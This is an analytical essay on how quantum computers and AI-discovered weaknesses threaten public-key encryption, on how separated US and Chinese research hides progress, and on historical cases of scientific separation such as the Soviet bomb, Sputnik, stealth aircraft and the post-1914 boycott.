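Public-key encryption lets two computers set up a private connection without having shared a secret beforehand. Each user has a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key. As far as anyone knows, ordinary computers would take far too long to compute the private key from the public one.

The oldest widely used system, RSA, relies on factoring. The public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. Columbia University computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that people have studied factoring for about 350 years. Elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer system, relies on a different problem and can use much shorter keys.

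Public-key methods have two main uses. They let two computers agree on a temporary key, which a faster cipher such as AES then uses to encrypt their messages. They also produce digital signatures, which prove that a software update or a website is genuine. Quantum computers threaten AES much less than they threaten public-key methods, but an attacker who breaks the key agreement gets the AES key and can read the messages.

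### How Shor's algorithm breaks it

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to factor large numbers quickly. Most of the method is ordinary arithmetic:

1. Pick a number a that shares no factor with N.
2. Find the period r, the smallest power for which a^r leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N.
3. If r is even, N divides the product (a^(r/2) − 1)(a^(r/2) + 1). The factors that N has in common with each bracket are usually the two primes. If not, try another a.

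If N = 15 and a = 7, the powers of 7 leave remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1 when divided by 15, so r is 4. Then 7² = 49, and the two brackets are 48 and 50. The largest factor that 15 shares with 48 is 3, and the largest it shares with 50 is 5.

Only the second step needs a quantum computer. For a number with hundreds of digits, the period is far too long for an ordinary computer to find by trying powers. A quantum computer can hold a vast number of exponents in one combined state, called a superposition, and calculate all their remainders together. Measuring that state directly would give just one remainder, which wouldn't reveal the period. So the computer first applies an operation called the quantum Fourier transform, which makes most wrong answers cancel out and leaves results that reveal the period. A variant of this method finds elliptic-curve keys.

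A spy agency can record encrypted data now and decrypt it later with a quantum computer, because the messages that set up the connection travel over the same cables and can be recorded too. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, believes this recording is happening. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that "Adversaries are already collecting encrypted information." Digital signatures don't face this threat, because an attacker has to forge one while people still rely on it.

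### Mosca's rule

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple planning rule. Data are exposed if

years they must stay secret + years needed to replace the encryption > years until a capable machine exists

Suppose data must stay secret for 10 years, replacing the encryption takes 8 years, and a quantum computer that can break the current encryption is 15 years away. A message sent today is safe because it only needs to stay secret until year 10. But a message sent in year 8, just before the new encryption is ready, must stay secret until year 18, three years after the machine arrives. Everything sent between year 5 and year 8 is at risk, which is 10 + 8 − 15 = 3 years of exposure.

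If replacement took only 4 years, the sum would be 14 and nothing would be exposed. Governments can't do much about how long their secrets matter or when a rival finishes its machine, so it makes more sense to work on speeding up replacement. For some secrets, faster replacement would still come too late. Bellovin writes that the NSA wants to keep certain information secret for 75 years or more, and somebody has already stored messages of that kind.

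Under this rule, a lack of visibility does harm because planners have to estimate when a capable machine will exist, and a secret machine makes their estimate too late. In the example, a machine that arrived unnoticed in year 12 would double the exposure to 6 years. But if a country had already replaced its encryption, only its old traffic would be exposed, however badly it had misjudged its rival.

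### How large a machine it would take

Estimates of how large a quantum computer is needed for codebreaking have fallen quickly. The size is measured in physical qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so engineers combine many of them into one more reliable logical qubit.

| Target | Physical qubits | Running time | Year of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | 2019 |
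| RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | 2025 |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes | 2026 |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | About 26,000 | Days | 2026 |

Craig Gidney of Google produced both RSA estimates, the earlier one with Martin Ekerå. The number of qubits required fell more than twentyfold from the first estimate to the second through better algorithms and error correction alone. Google researchers also produced the estimate for the faster elliptic-curve attack. The last row comes from researchers at Caltech and the startup Oratomic, who assumed a machine made of single atoms held by lasers. Operations on atoms are slow, but the machine can move the atoms around, which allows error correction with far fewer qubits.

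All four are calculations about machines that don't exist. They also estimate only what it takes to break one key, but modern connections use a new key each time. A machine that needs a week per key could break about 50 a year, while one that needs ten minutes could break about 50,000. The first capable machine might therefore threaten only a few hundred carefully chosen conversations, though that would still be plenty for an intelligence agency.

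### American and Chinese machines

The quantum computers publicly known in 2025 were thousands of times smaller than the superconducting designs in the table. The United States and China appeared close in superconducting chips, the type that both Google and China's leading group favor.

| Machine | Announced | Qubits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Willow | December 2024 | 105 | Error correction improves as the code grows, by a factor of 2.14 per step |
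| Zuchongzhi 3.0, University of Science and Technology of China | March 2025 | 105 | Errors in about 0.4% of two-qubit operations, close to Willow |
| Quantinuum's Helios (US and UK) | November 2025 | 98 | Errors in about 0.08% of two-qubit operations; 48 logical qubits |
| Zuchongzhi 3.2, same Chinese university | December 2025 | 107 | Error correction improves by a factor of 1.40 per step |

The factors in the last column matter more than the number of qubits. Both groups used the surface code, which arranges physical qubits in a square grid. Its size, or distance d, is the number of data qubits along one side, and a logical qubit takes about 2d² physical ones. Each time d grows by 2, the logical error rate falls by a factor Λ:

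error(d) = error(7) / Λ^((d − 7)/2)

Both groups reached d = 7. To cut the error rate by another factor of a million, Google's Λ of 2.14 would require d = 45, or about 4,000 physical qubits per logical qubit. The Chinese Λ of 1.40 would require d = 91, or about 16,500. Qubit counts alone don't show this difference, because the two chips are almost the same size. A small improvement in qubit quality can greatly reduce the number needed.

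Progress on other designs makes any ranking harder. In 2025 a Caltech group trapped about 6,100 atoms and a Chinese group arranged about 2,000 in a fraction of a second, though neither array was a working computer. Bellovin wrote in December 2026 that predictions still vary widely on whether and when big enough quantum computers will exist.

### Whether a secret machine would leave traces

Outsiders would probably notice the start of a secret quantum program. Quantum computing is a small field in which people know each other's work, and a group that led it in 2025 could hardly stop publishing without anyone noticing. But outsiders could not tell from the silence how far the group had got, since it could mean success, a military contract or a failed project.

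Hiring would leave traces too, as graduates went to work for an employer that never published. But China trains many quantum physicists of its own, and Americans who no longer meet them at conferences are less likely to know where they went.

The equipment needed to build a codebreaking quantum computer depends on its design. Superconducting qubits work only at temperatures close to absolute zero, inside machines called dilution refrigerators. The largest superconducting chip of 2023 put about 1,100 qubits in one refrigerator. At that density, a million qubits would take about 900 refrigerators, too many to order discreetly. An atom-based machine with 26,000 qubits would need lasers, cameras and vacuum chambers, which hundreds of ordinary physics laboratories also buy. If the lower estimates are right, a codebreaking machine might fit in one building and look much like a university laboratory.

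The open literature is becoming less complete on the American side as well. When Google published its elliptic-curve estimate, it withheld the detailed circuits and released a mathematical proof that they existed, which let foreign researchers check the claim without learning the method. This is a sensible way to warn people, but it also means that rivals can no longer learn everything the leading groups know by reading their papers.

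### How far quantum research has separated

Washington has cut quantum ties with China more directly than most other ties. In May 2024 the Commerce Department added 22 Chinese organizations to its trade blacklist for their part in China's quantum program, including the University of Science and Technology of China, which built the Zuchongzhi chips. American suppliers now need a license to send them equipment or unpublished technical know-how. The listing does not forbid joint papers, but many American universities would rather avoid the legal risk.

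In September 2024 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on quantum computers and related equipment, such as very cold refrigerators and control chips. A machine with as few as 34 qubits can need a license if its error rate is low enough, and any machine with 2,000 or more qubits needs one. In January 2025 the Treasury Department's ban on many American investments in Chinese quantum companies took effect.

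The effects of these measures will take time to appear in joint papers, for the reason Simon and Wagner gave about publications in general. Even before 2024, some of China's most important quantum ties were with Europe. Pan Jianwei, who leads the group behind Zuchongzhi, earned his doctorate in Vienna, and in 2017 he and his former supervisor used a Chinese satellite to secure a video call between Beijing and Vienna.

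China has also concentrated the work in state laboratories. The technology companies Alibaba and Baidu closed their quantum laboratories in 2023 and 2024 and gave the equipment to a university and a state-backed institute. In the United States, much of the best hardware belongs to companies that publish their results and plans because they need investors and customers. Americans therefore probably know less about Chinese quantum computing than Chinese researchers know about American work. The reverse seems to be true for the most advanced AI models.

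Export controls on equipment may make this worse over time. China used to buy most of its dilution refrigerators from Finnish and British companies, whose orders gave a rough idea of how fast Chinese laboratories were growing. Chinese companies now sell their own. The controls probably slowed some Chinese groups, but Western governments can no longer count the purchases that move to Chinese suppliers.

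### "Quantum surprise" since 2018

The worry dates back to at least 2018, when Elsa Kania asked whether AI and quantum computing might together bring about a military revolution. Her paper, *Is China seeking "quantum surprise?"*, was published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Kania also warned of hype, writing that both technologies were still young and had limits that would keep them from reaching their full potential quickly.

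That caution has held up well for quantum computing. China has mostly announced its advances in journals and through state media, which suggests that it has wanted prestige at least as much as secrecy. But the announcements are weak evidence about what it may have kept secret, because a government can publicize its physics research while hiding its codebreaking.

Quantum sensors have advanced too. They measure gravity, magnetic fields or motion precisely, and could help ships and aircraft navigate when an enemy jams satellite signals. A sensor that could find submarines across oceans would upset the nuclear balance, but the signals from a submarine fade quickly with distance and the sea is full of magnetic noise. A more likely surprise is a sensor that works somewhat better than expected at short range. The other side could notice that its submarines were being followed and change how it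 used them.

AI has advanced faster than Kania had reason to expect. In 2026, the most urgent warning about encryption followed discoveries by AI models that did not need a quantum computer.

### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

On December 2, 2026, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption for ordinary computers designed to resist quantum attack. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

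Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had promptly told the government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

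VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately to the government since the summer. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work. The New York Times had also reported that the NSA had asked for a pause. The agency has since disputed such reports, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, so the public accounts of what it asked for conflict.

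Nobody has said publicly which systems are affected. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, compared the NSA's new advice with its standing recommendations and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much internet traffic, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Bellovin also reads the advice as a sign that some curves are vulnerable. He adds that the NSA still accepts RSA with long enough keys, which suggests that AI has made no progress on factoring.

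Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already recommended a larger curve and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. The new advice would include them whether or not anyone had found an attack. This is a good objection to Valsorda's inference, but it gives no reason to think the smaller curves are safe, and outsiders can't settle the matter from the wording of the advice.

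They can't check the findings either. Writing about an earlier set of AI discoveries in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explained that a complete attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. A partial speed-up takes much more expert work to confirm. Without the code or the mathematics, the public has to rely on the companies and the government.

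### Whether such discoveries stay in one country

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, thinks secrecy of this kind cannot last. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay "within national borders or a handful of AI laboratories". She wants researchers to disclose dangerous findings carefully but not to slow down, because rivals will make similar discoveries anyway. Goldwasser has a stake in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

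The best evidence for Goldwasser's view is that two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months. If any sufficiently strong model can do the mathematics, a Chinese company could find them too. Chinese companies also now know that there are weaknesses to find, and Valsorda's public guess suggests where to look.

But Anthropic and OpenAI are close rivals with similar resources, so their similar timing is weak evidence of when a company several months behind would make the same discovery. Chinese companies trail released American models by roughly three to seven months, and the findings came from unreleased models. The attack might also need more computing power than Chinese companies can spare. An American head start of half a year or more seems quite possible. Theft could nearly eliminate that lead, since a mathematical method may fit in a few pages and needs no special factory.

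The secrecy had little to do with separation between the countries. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the outside experts who know the details appear to be sworn to secrecy, and they risk losing access to information if they talk. Most American cryptographers knew as little about the findings as Chinese ones did. More joint research would not have revealed the findings to anyone in Beijing, and it would not alert anyone in Washington to a similar discovery in a Chinese state laboratory.

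The American findings also became public partly because companies made them. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on the same encryption as everyone else and wanted it fixed. A spy agency that made the same discovery might have used it for years. So a government might be able to keep such a discovery secret for longer than the few months that this one stayed secret.

### How much the new encryption limits the damage

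Post-quantum cryptography is the main defense against both quantum computers and the new AI findings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its first post-quantum standards in 2024. The most important for secrecy is ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a key. ML-DSA is used for digital signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI say that their findings do not affect these standards.

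Much of the internet has already started to switch. Ryan (2026) writes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, and that Signal and iMessage use it. Signatures are further behind because engineers hurried to protect the traffic that spies could record. That order made sense while the danger was a distant quantum computer. If an ordinary computer can attack some current systems, forged signatures become a nearer problem, so Valsorda says that replacing current signature schemes is now urgent too.

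*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order earlier in 2026 moved the federal deadline for the switch from 2035 to 2030, and that Google is aiming for 2029. New purchases for national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. Under Mosca's rule, finishing the replacement five years sooner removes five years of exposed traffic, or all of it if there was less than five years' worth.

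The switch can't protect anything that an eavesdropper has already recorded under the old encryption. It will also be slow for equipment that is hard to update, such as military radios and industrial controllers. A secret codebreaker's best targets would then be limited to old archives and neglected systems. Those could still be valuable, but they are a much weaker basis for lasting power than a rival's current messages.

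Security then depends on the replacements, and researchers have begun using AI to test those too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. According to Green, the attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so outsiders can easily check it. Anthropic also described a better attack on a cut-down version of AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, and finding a flaw in HAWK before anyone depended on it clearly helped defenders.

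The results Anthropic published on November 30 were more directly relevant to the standards. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Both standards use structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes the encryption faster. Anthropic's models found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. These papers are separate from the undisclosed weaknesses, although some news reports treated them as the same.

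CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, explains how the attack can be a serious theoretical result and still be useless in practice. For a lattice of fixed rank (the number of structured blocks it contains), the number of steps grows roughly like

n^(c × log n)

where n is the size of each block and c is some constant. That is far slower growth than experts had expected. Both standards use n = 256. If c were 1, with logarithms to base 2, the attack would take 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, steps, which would be alarming. If c were 16, it would take 2¹⁰²⁴, which no machine could ever perform. The group estimates that the real cost is far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even for the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks are much cheaper, and they are already out of reach.

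The group expects the attack to improve but does not know whether it will ever need less computation than the older attacks. It recommends continuing the switch, because a far smaller quantum computer would be enough to break existing systems. It also recommends hybrids, which combine two schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. Anthropic reported no improved attack on unstructured lattices, which are slower to use but could serve as a fallback.

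*AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warns of a worse possibility, that AI might undermine the assumptions behind public-key encryption more generally. No public evidence shows that this is happening. Someone breaking codes in secret might have wanted to keep the July and November results hidden, but both reached the people who design the defenses.

China may not follow the same standards. It has its own elliptic-curve system, and in 2025 it invited proposals for its own post-quantum algorithms. If the two countries end up with different encryption, a single mathematical discovery is less likely to expose both. But fewer foreign cryptographers would then test each country's system publicly, so a weakness known only to one government's codebreakers could stay hidden longer.

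## Comparing earlier separations between scientific communities

The separation between American and Chinese researchers is too recent for anyone to know where it will lead. Older separations have ended, so we can ask how far apart the two communities were, what one side missed, whether it could have known, how long the lead lasted and whether it was decisive. The Soviet atomic bomb, Sputnik and American stealth aircraft are famous surprises. Economists have also measured the effects of two less famous cases, the boycott of German scientists after the First World War and the isolation of Soviet mathematicians.

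### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1949

In early 1939, physicists in several countries learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each fission released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the result would be a chain reaction and possibly a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York to escape the coming war, wanted laboratories outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject.

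Under the plan Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret*, physicists would still send their papers to journals, which would record who came first but delay printing, and friendly laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately. Several leading British and American physicists agreed, some of them reluctantly, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris did not. The group disliked secrecy, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, feared losing credit and funding to anyone who published first, and thought a bomb was many years away. So the key measurements appeared in print that spring, and self-censorship became fairly complete only more than a year later. The journal Physical Review then held back research relevant to the bomb until 1946, according to APS News (2024).

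Before physicists stopped publishing their work on fission, they had already reported that a fission releases two or three neutrons and that the rare isotope uranium-235 is the one that matters. The findings that made a bomb practical came in the spring of 1940 and stayed secret: carbon can slow neutrons well enough to run a reactor, a reactor can make plutonium, and enough uranium-235 could be separated for a bomb. The secrecy probably had some effect, since German physicists could not read the American results on carbon, got a misleading result of their own, and relied on heavy water, which was very scarce.

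But Weart also reports that groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all concluded, without publishing it, that a reactor would work if they could find the right material to slow the neutrons. They had started from the same published facts, and the next step was fairly obvious.

Soviet interest in a bomb began with published papers. Maslov (1941) argued for military work on uranium in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, citing research published mostly abroad. Leading Soviet scientists rejected a proposal from Maslov and a colleague as impractical, and the government decided in 1941 not to pursue a weapon, according to the Wilson Center's *Conclusion on Proposal of Maslov and Spinel*.

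In 1942, a young physicist named Georgy Flerov searched the journals and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City. He wrote to Stalin that these countries must be working on a bomb.

This story probably gives Flerov's letter too much weight. Högselius and Klüppelberg report in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence had learned of the British and American efforts soon after June 1941. The Wilson Center traces Stalin's small bomb program of late 1942 or early 1943 to both scientists and intelligence reports. The physicists' silence was one warning among several, but it revealed what they most wanted to hide, that other governments took the idea seriously.

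Espionage then shortened the American lead. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of its design in 1945. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949, so the lead lasted just over four years. The Soviet Union had known about the American project long before the first test, so it spent that whole period catching up to a program it knew existed.

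### How far the CIA missed the Soviet bomb

Langan Riekhof and Lin write that the Soviet test came "at least five years earlier" than intelligence estimates had anticipated. They cite a July 1948 memorandum to President Truman, but it doesn't support that figure. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gives mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was even remotely possible and mid-1953 as the most probable date. The test came about ten months before the earliest date and just under four years before the most probable one.

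*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) collects the other estimates from those years. They varied, but none dated the first Soviet bomb as late as five years after the test.

| Estimate | Earliest date | Most likely date |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| CIA, June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| CIA, December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
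| CIA, July 1948, repeated August 24, 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee, July 1948 | None given | By January 1951 |

The CIA issued its last pre-test estimate five days beforehand. Steury writes that the projections had become "more precise but less accurate".

Separation explains part of the mistake. The CIA's analysts were physicists and engineers who had hoped to follow Soviet work through published papers. But Soviet scientists had stopped openly discussing fields related to atomic energy when war broke out, and according to CIA field reports, no useful scientific information was coming out of the country by March 1948. The analysts relied instead on what they could count, above all uranium. Prewar surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore. Western governments had also bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment, and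 the analysts assumed that these measures were working.

They also had evidence to the contrary. From December 1946, a chemical engineer in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant was making very pure calcium. The plant soon shipped 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, while the whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for so much pure calcium was to extract uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month. Shipping papers, wartime aerial photographs and chemical tests supported the report. The CIA noted in June 1947 that the calcium seemed meant for two large reactors, but reasoned that the Soviet Union could not have enough uranium to supply them. In fact, the Soviet Union was already mining usable ore in the Urals.

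The available information made an earlier date for the first Soviet atomic bomb look likely, but analysts gave more weight to the export restrictions and the geology. Someone estimating Chinese AI progress from a count of advanced chips could make a similar mistake. More contact with Soviet physicists might have helped, but scientists in a secret weapons program could hardly have talked freely with Americans.

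The United States found signs of the first Soviet nuclear test within 11 days of the explosion. It had begun routinely sampling the air for radioactive traces by the spring of 1949, and the CIA's director told Truman about abnormal radioactivity on September 9, according to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*. Everyone had expected a Soviet bomb eventually, but the timing worried people, according to American Heritage's *1949 Fifty Years Ago*. The test was still a strategic surprise, since it helped push the United States toward the hydrogen bomb.

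Whether a technological lead is decisive can depend on the strength of the rival. The American atomic bomb helped end the war with Japan, which was close to defeat and had no way to match it. The American monopoly on the bomb was not decisive against the Soviet Union, which over the next four years tightened its control of Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb.

### Sputnik, 1957

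The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. It had publicly signaled its plan beforehand. In the summer of 1955, days after the White House announced an American satellite program, a Soviet scientist said that his country would launch one too. In 1957 a Soviet amateur radio magazine published the frequencies the satellite would use. That August, the Soviet news agency announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile, the kind of rocket that could also launch a satellite.

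Sputnik shocked Americans anyway. Langan Riekhof and Lin argue that they were surprised because a country they regarded as backward had launched a satellite first, not because anyone had thought it impossible. Sputnik's weight mattered too, because a rocket that could put it in orbit could probably carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. It weighed about 84 kilograms, more than eight times as much as the satellite the United States was planning.

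The Soviet lead in launching a satellite lasted 119 days, until the United States launched Explorer 1 on January 31, 1958. Even that short lead resulted partly from an American choice. The US Army had a rocket in 1956 that might have reached orbit with small changes, but the government had assigned the satellite launch to a different program, which was still having trouble with its rocket.

The reaction lasted much longer. The US government created the Advanced Research Projects Agency in 1958, and politicians warned of a "missile gap" favoring the Soviet Union. In 1961, American spy satellites showed that the Soviet Union had only a few long-range missiles and that the United States was ahead. Poor visibility had led Americans first to underestimate Soviet rockets and then to overestimate them. More published information would have done little to prevent the first mistake, just as DeepSeek's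 published methods did little to prepare Washington for the company's success.

### Soviet diffraction theory and American stealth aircraft

Open publication can also lead to surprise. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a book in Moscow on how waves scatter off sharp-edged objects. The authorities apparently saw no military value in it. The US Air Force had it translated in 1971, and a few years later Denys Overholser, an engineer at Lockheed, used the theory to help predict how an aircraft would appear on radar.

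Radar detects an aircraft by the radio waves that bounce off it. Engineers could already estimate the reflection from a smooth surface with a method called physical optics, but the method goes wrong near edges. Ufimtsev worked out a correction:

total echo = physical-optics echo + edge correction

The correction for edges hardly matters on an ordinary aircraft. But if designers tilt every surface to reflect the radar beam away, the edges can produce much of the remaining echo. Suppose physical optics predicts a wave of strength 1 and the edges add 3 in step with it. An echo's power is the square of its strength, so the real echo is 4² = 16 times as powerful as predicted. Radar range grows with the fourth root of that power, so the enemy would detect the aircraft from twice as far away as its designers expected.

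Lockheed flew a test aircraft in 1977 and had the F-117 ready for combat in 1983. Ben Rich, who ran the division that built it, later gave Ufimtsev's theory much of the credit, although accounts differ on how much the first design owed to it. Computers, materials and a large secret budget mattered too. The Soviet Union had the theory first but did not build a comparable aircraft.

The Soviet government knew fairly early that stealth aircraft were coming, because the US defense secretary announced the general program in 1980. But China did not put its own stealth fighter into service until around 2017, and Russia until around 2020, more than three decades after the F-117. This is by far the longest lead of the three cases, and it had little to do with hidden research, since the theory was public from the start.

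Stealth technology gave the United States a real advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, but the Soviet Union collapsed for other reasons. The advantage was also incomplete. In 1999 a Serbian unit shot down an F-117 with a Soviet-designed missile from the 1960s.

Open publication helps whichever country reads the work and can use it, so it does not necessarily protect the country that publishes. In Ufimtsev's case, Americans learned what Soviet physicists knew, while the Soviet Union learned little about how Lockheed was using that knowledge. Chinese engineers who read American AI papers, and American engineers who study Chinese models, could surprise each other in the same way.

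### What the boycott after the First World War did to science

*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) provides the best measurement of how separation affects research. In 1914, World War I split scientists into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany. Allied scientists then kept German scientists out of most international meetings until 1926, to punish them for supporting the war.

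The separation during the First World War was severe. Iaria and colleagues used arrival stamps to measure how long after publication journals reached Harvard's library. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days before the war, about 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. For the British journal Nature, the delay grew only from 10 to 27 days. There were 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

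Iaria and colleagues studied how this affected research by matching papers from 160 leading journals to lists of university scientists. The share of scientists' references that went to recent work from the enemy camp fell by 0.22 relative to the share for recent work from their own country, a drop of about 85 percent. Most of the drop probably came from scientists not knowing about the new work rather than refusing to cite it, because they kept citing enemy papers from before the war at the usual rate.

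Research also diverged. Iaria and colleagues used software that recognizes related words to compare paper titles. Similarity to the other camp's papers fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to similarity to papers from home. Leaving out chemists, who did the most weapons work, hardly changed this result. Papers from neutral countries showed no such drop.

They then asked whether scientists became less productive when they lost access to the best foreign work. A simplified form of their comparison is

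change in output = β × prewar reliance on top enemy research

where reliance is the share of citations in a scientist's field and country that went to such research, and output is in standard deviations. For papers that ended up among the most cited 1 percent, β was about −1.73. A field that took six percentage points more of its citations from that work, rather than from equally good work at home, would therefore lose about 0.10 standard deviations. That is roughly the difference they found between American biochemists, who had relied heavily on Germany, and American biologists, who had not. The biochemists published 0.15 fewer papers a year, a relative drop of about a third. For Italian physicists, who relied even more on enemy research, the drop was 55 percent.

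Losing access to the very best research did the most harm. When Iaria and colleagues widened their definition of top research to the top 3 percent, β shrank to −0.78. Scientists who depended on top enemy research also produced less work that led to Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. Their relative output had not recovered by 1930.

A world war disrupts science in many ways, which makes the effect of losing access to foreign research harder to isolate. Iaria and colleagues' results held when they compared scientists in the same camp, field and year. But scientists who relied on foreign research from their own camp also seemed to lose some output, though less than those who relied on research from outside it, and for the top 1 percent the two losses are not clearly different. The results are good evidence that losing access to foreign research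 slows science, but the size of the effect is less certain. The study also compares groups of scientists, so it does not measure the effect on science as a whole.

The case offers little evidence of decisive surprise. Germany surprised the Allies with a large chlorine gas attack in April 1915, but Britain used chlorine itself five months later. The most important discovery in physics during the boycott also reached Britain quickly despite it. Werner Heisenberg worked out a new theory of quantum mechanics in Germany in the summer of 1925 and visited Cambridge that July. Paul Dirac, a student there, saw proofs of Heisenberg's paper within weeks and had his own version of the theory ready by November.

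### How far Soviet mathematics had diverged

Soviet and American mathematicians were separated for much longer. From the 1930s to the late 1980s, Soviet authorities controlled travel, opened letters and required special permission to publish abroad. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) uses the end of this isolation to study its effects.

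American and Soviet mathematicians had specialized in very different subjects. Between 1984 and 1989, the Americans published about three times as many papers overall. But for every American paper in integral equations, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4, compared with only 0.06 in statistics.

Much of this came from chance and habit. Andrey Kolmogorov trained generations of students in Moscow in the subjects he cared about, while American mathematicians followed their own teachers. Money and politics mattered too. Soviet mathematicians had few computers, and working in statistics could be dangerous because the government wanted particular results. Isolation allowed these differences to persist.

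Americans could have read more Soviet work than they did. American organizations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, though the best results often appeared in books that nobody translated. After 1990, Soviet papers' share of American citations about tripled. Even the citation share of papers from before the collapse rose to about 40 percent above its earlier trend once Americans could easily meet or telephone their authors.

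Borjas and Doran give an example from space science of translated research being overlooked. In January 1962, NASA announced that a satellite had found a radiation belt with an unexpected boundary 40,000 miles from Earth. Soviet rockets had found the same belt in 1959, and English translations had reported it in 1960 and 1961.

Personal contact could be valuable. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, about it. Soviet mathematicians turned out to have done a lot of work on such problems.

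American mathematicians did not become more productive on average after Soviet mathematicians emigrated. Of more than 12,000 Soviet mathematicians in Borjas and Doran's data, 1,051 emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Borjas and Doran also scored about 29,000 Americans by how closely their earlier research subjects matched Soviet ones. A mathematician whose subjects matched perfectly published about 0.13 fewer papers a year after 1992 than one whose subjects were unrelated. Over 17 years that adds up to 2.2 papers, about a third of the average American's output of 6.8. This comparison is an extreme case, because even among the most prolific Americans the match was usually far from perfect.

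The most exposed quarter of Americans also published about a fifth fewer papers in the most cited tenth. Those who wrote with a Soviet émigré did not see this decline. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the papers other Americans no longer published, and there is little sign that total output grew much.

In the study of the boycott, by contrast, losing foreign knowledge made scientists less productive. The results probably differ mainly because the Soviet mathematicians brought new ideas but also competed for a limited number of university posts and for space in journals. Borjas and Doran measured the combined effect, so their results do not show that the ideas were worthless, but they do make it harder to argue that reopening contact always speeds up research.

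The divergence also produced no known strategic surprise, and the two sides sometimes made the same discovery. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook in North America and Leonid Levin in Moscow independently showed that many hard computing problems are, in a precise sense, equally hard.

### Why famous surprises are a poor sample

These cases are much stronger evidence that separation slows research and makes it diverge than that it leads to decisive surprise. There are thousands of researchers to compare for signs of slower or divergent work, but only a few famous stories about decisive surprise. In none of those stories did a hidden advance give one great power lasting power over another.

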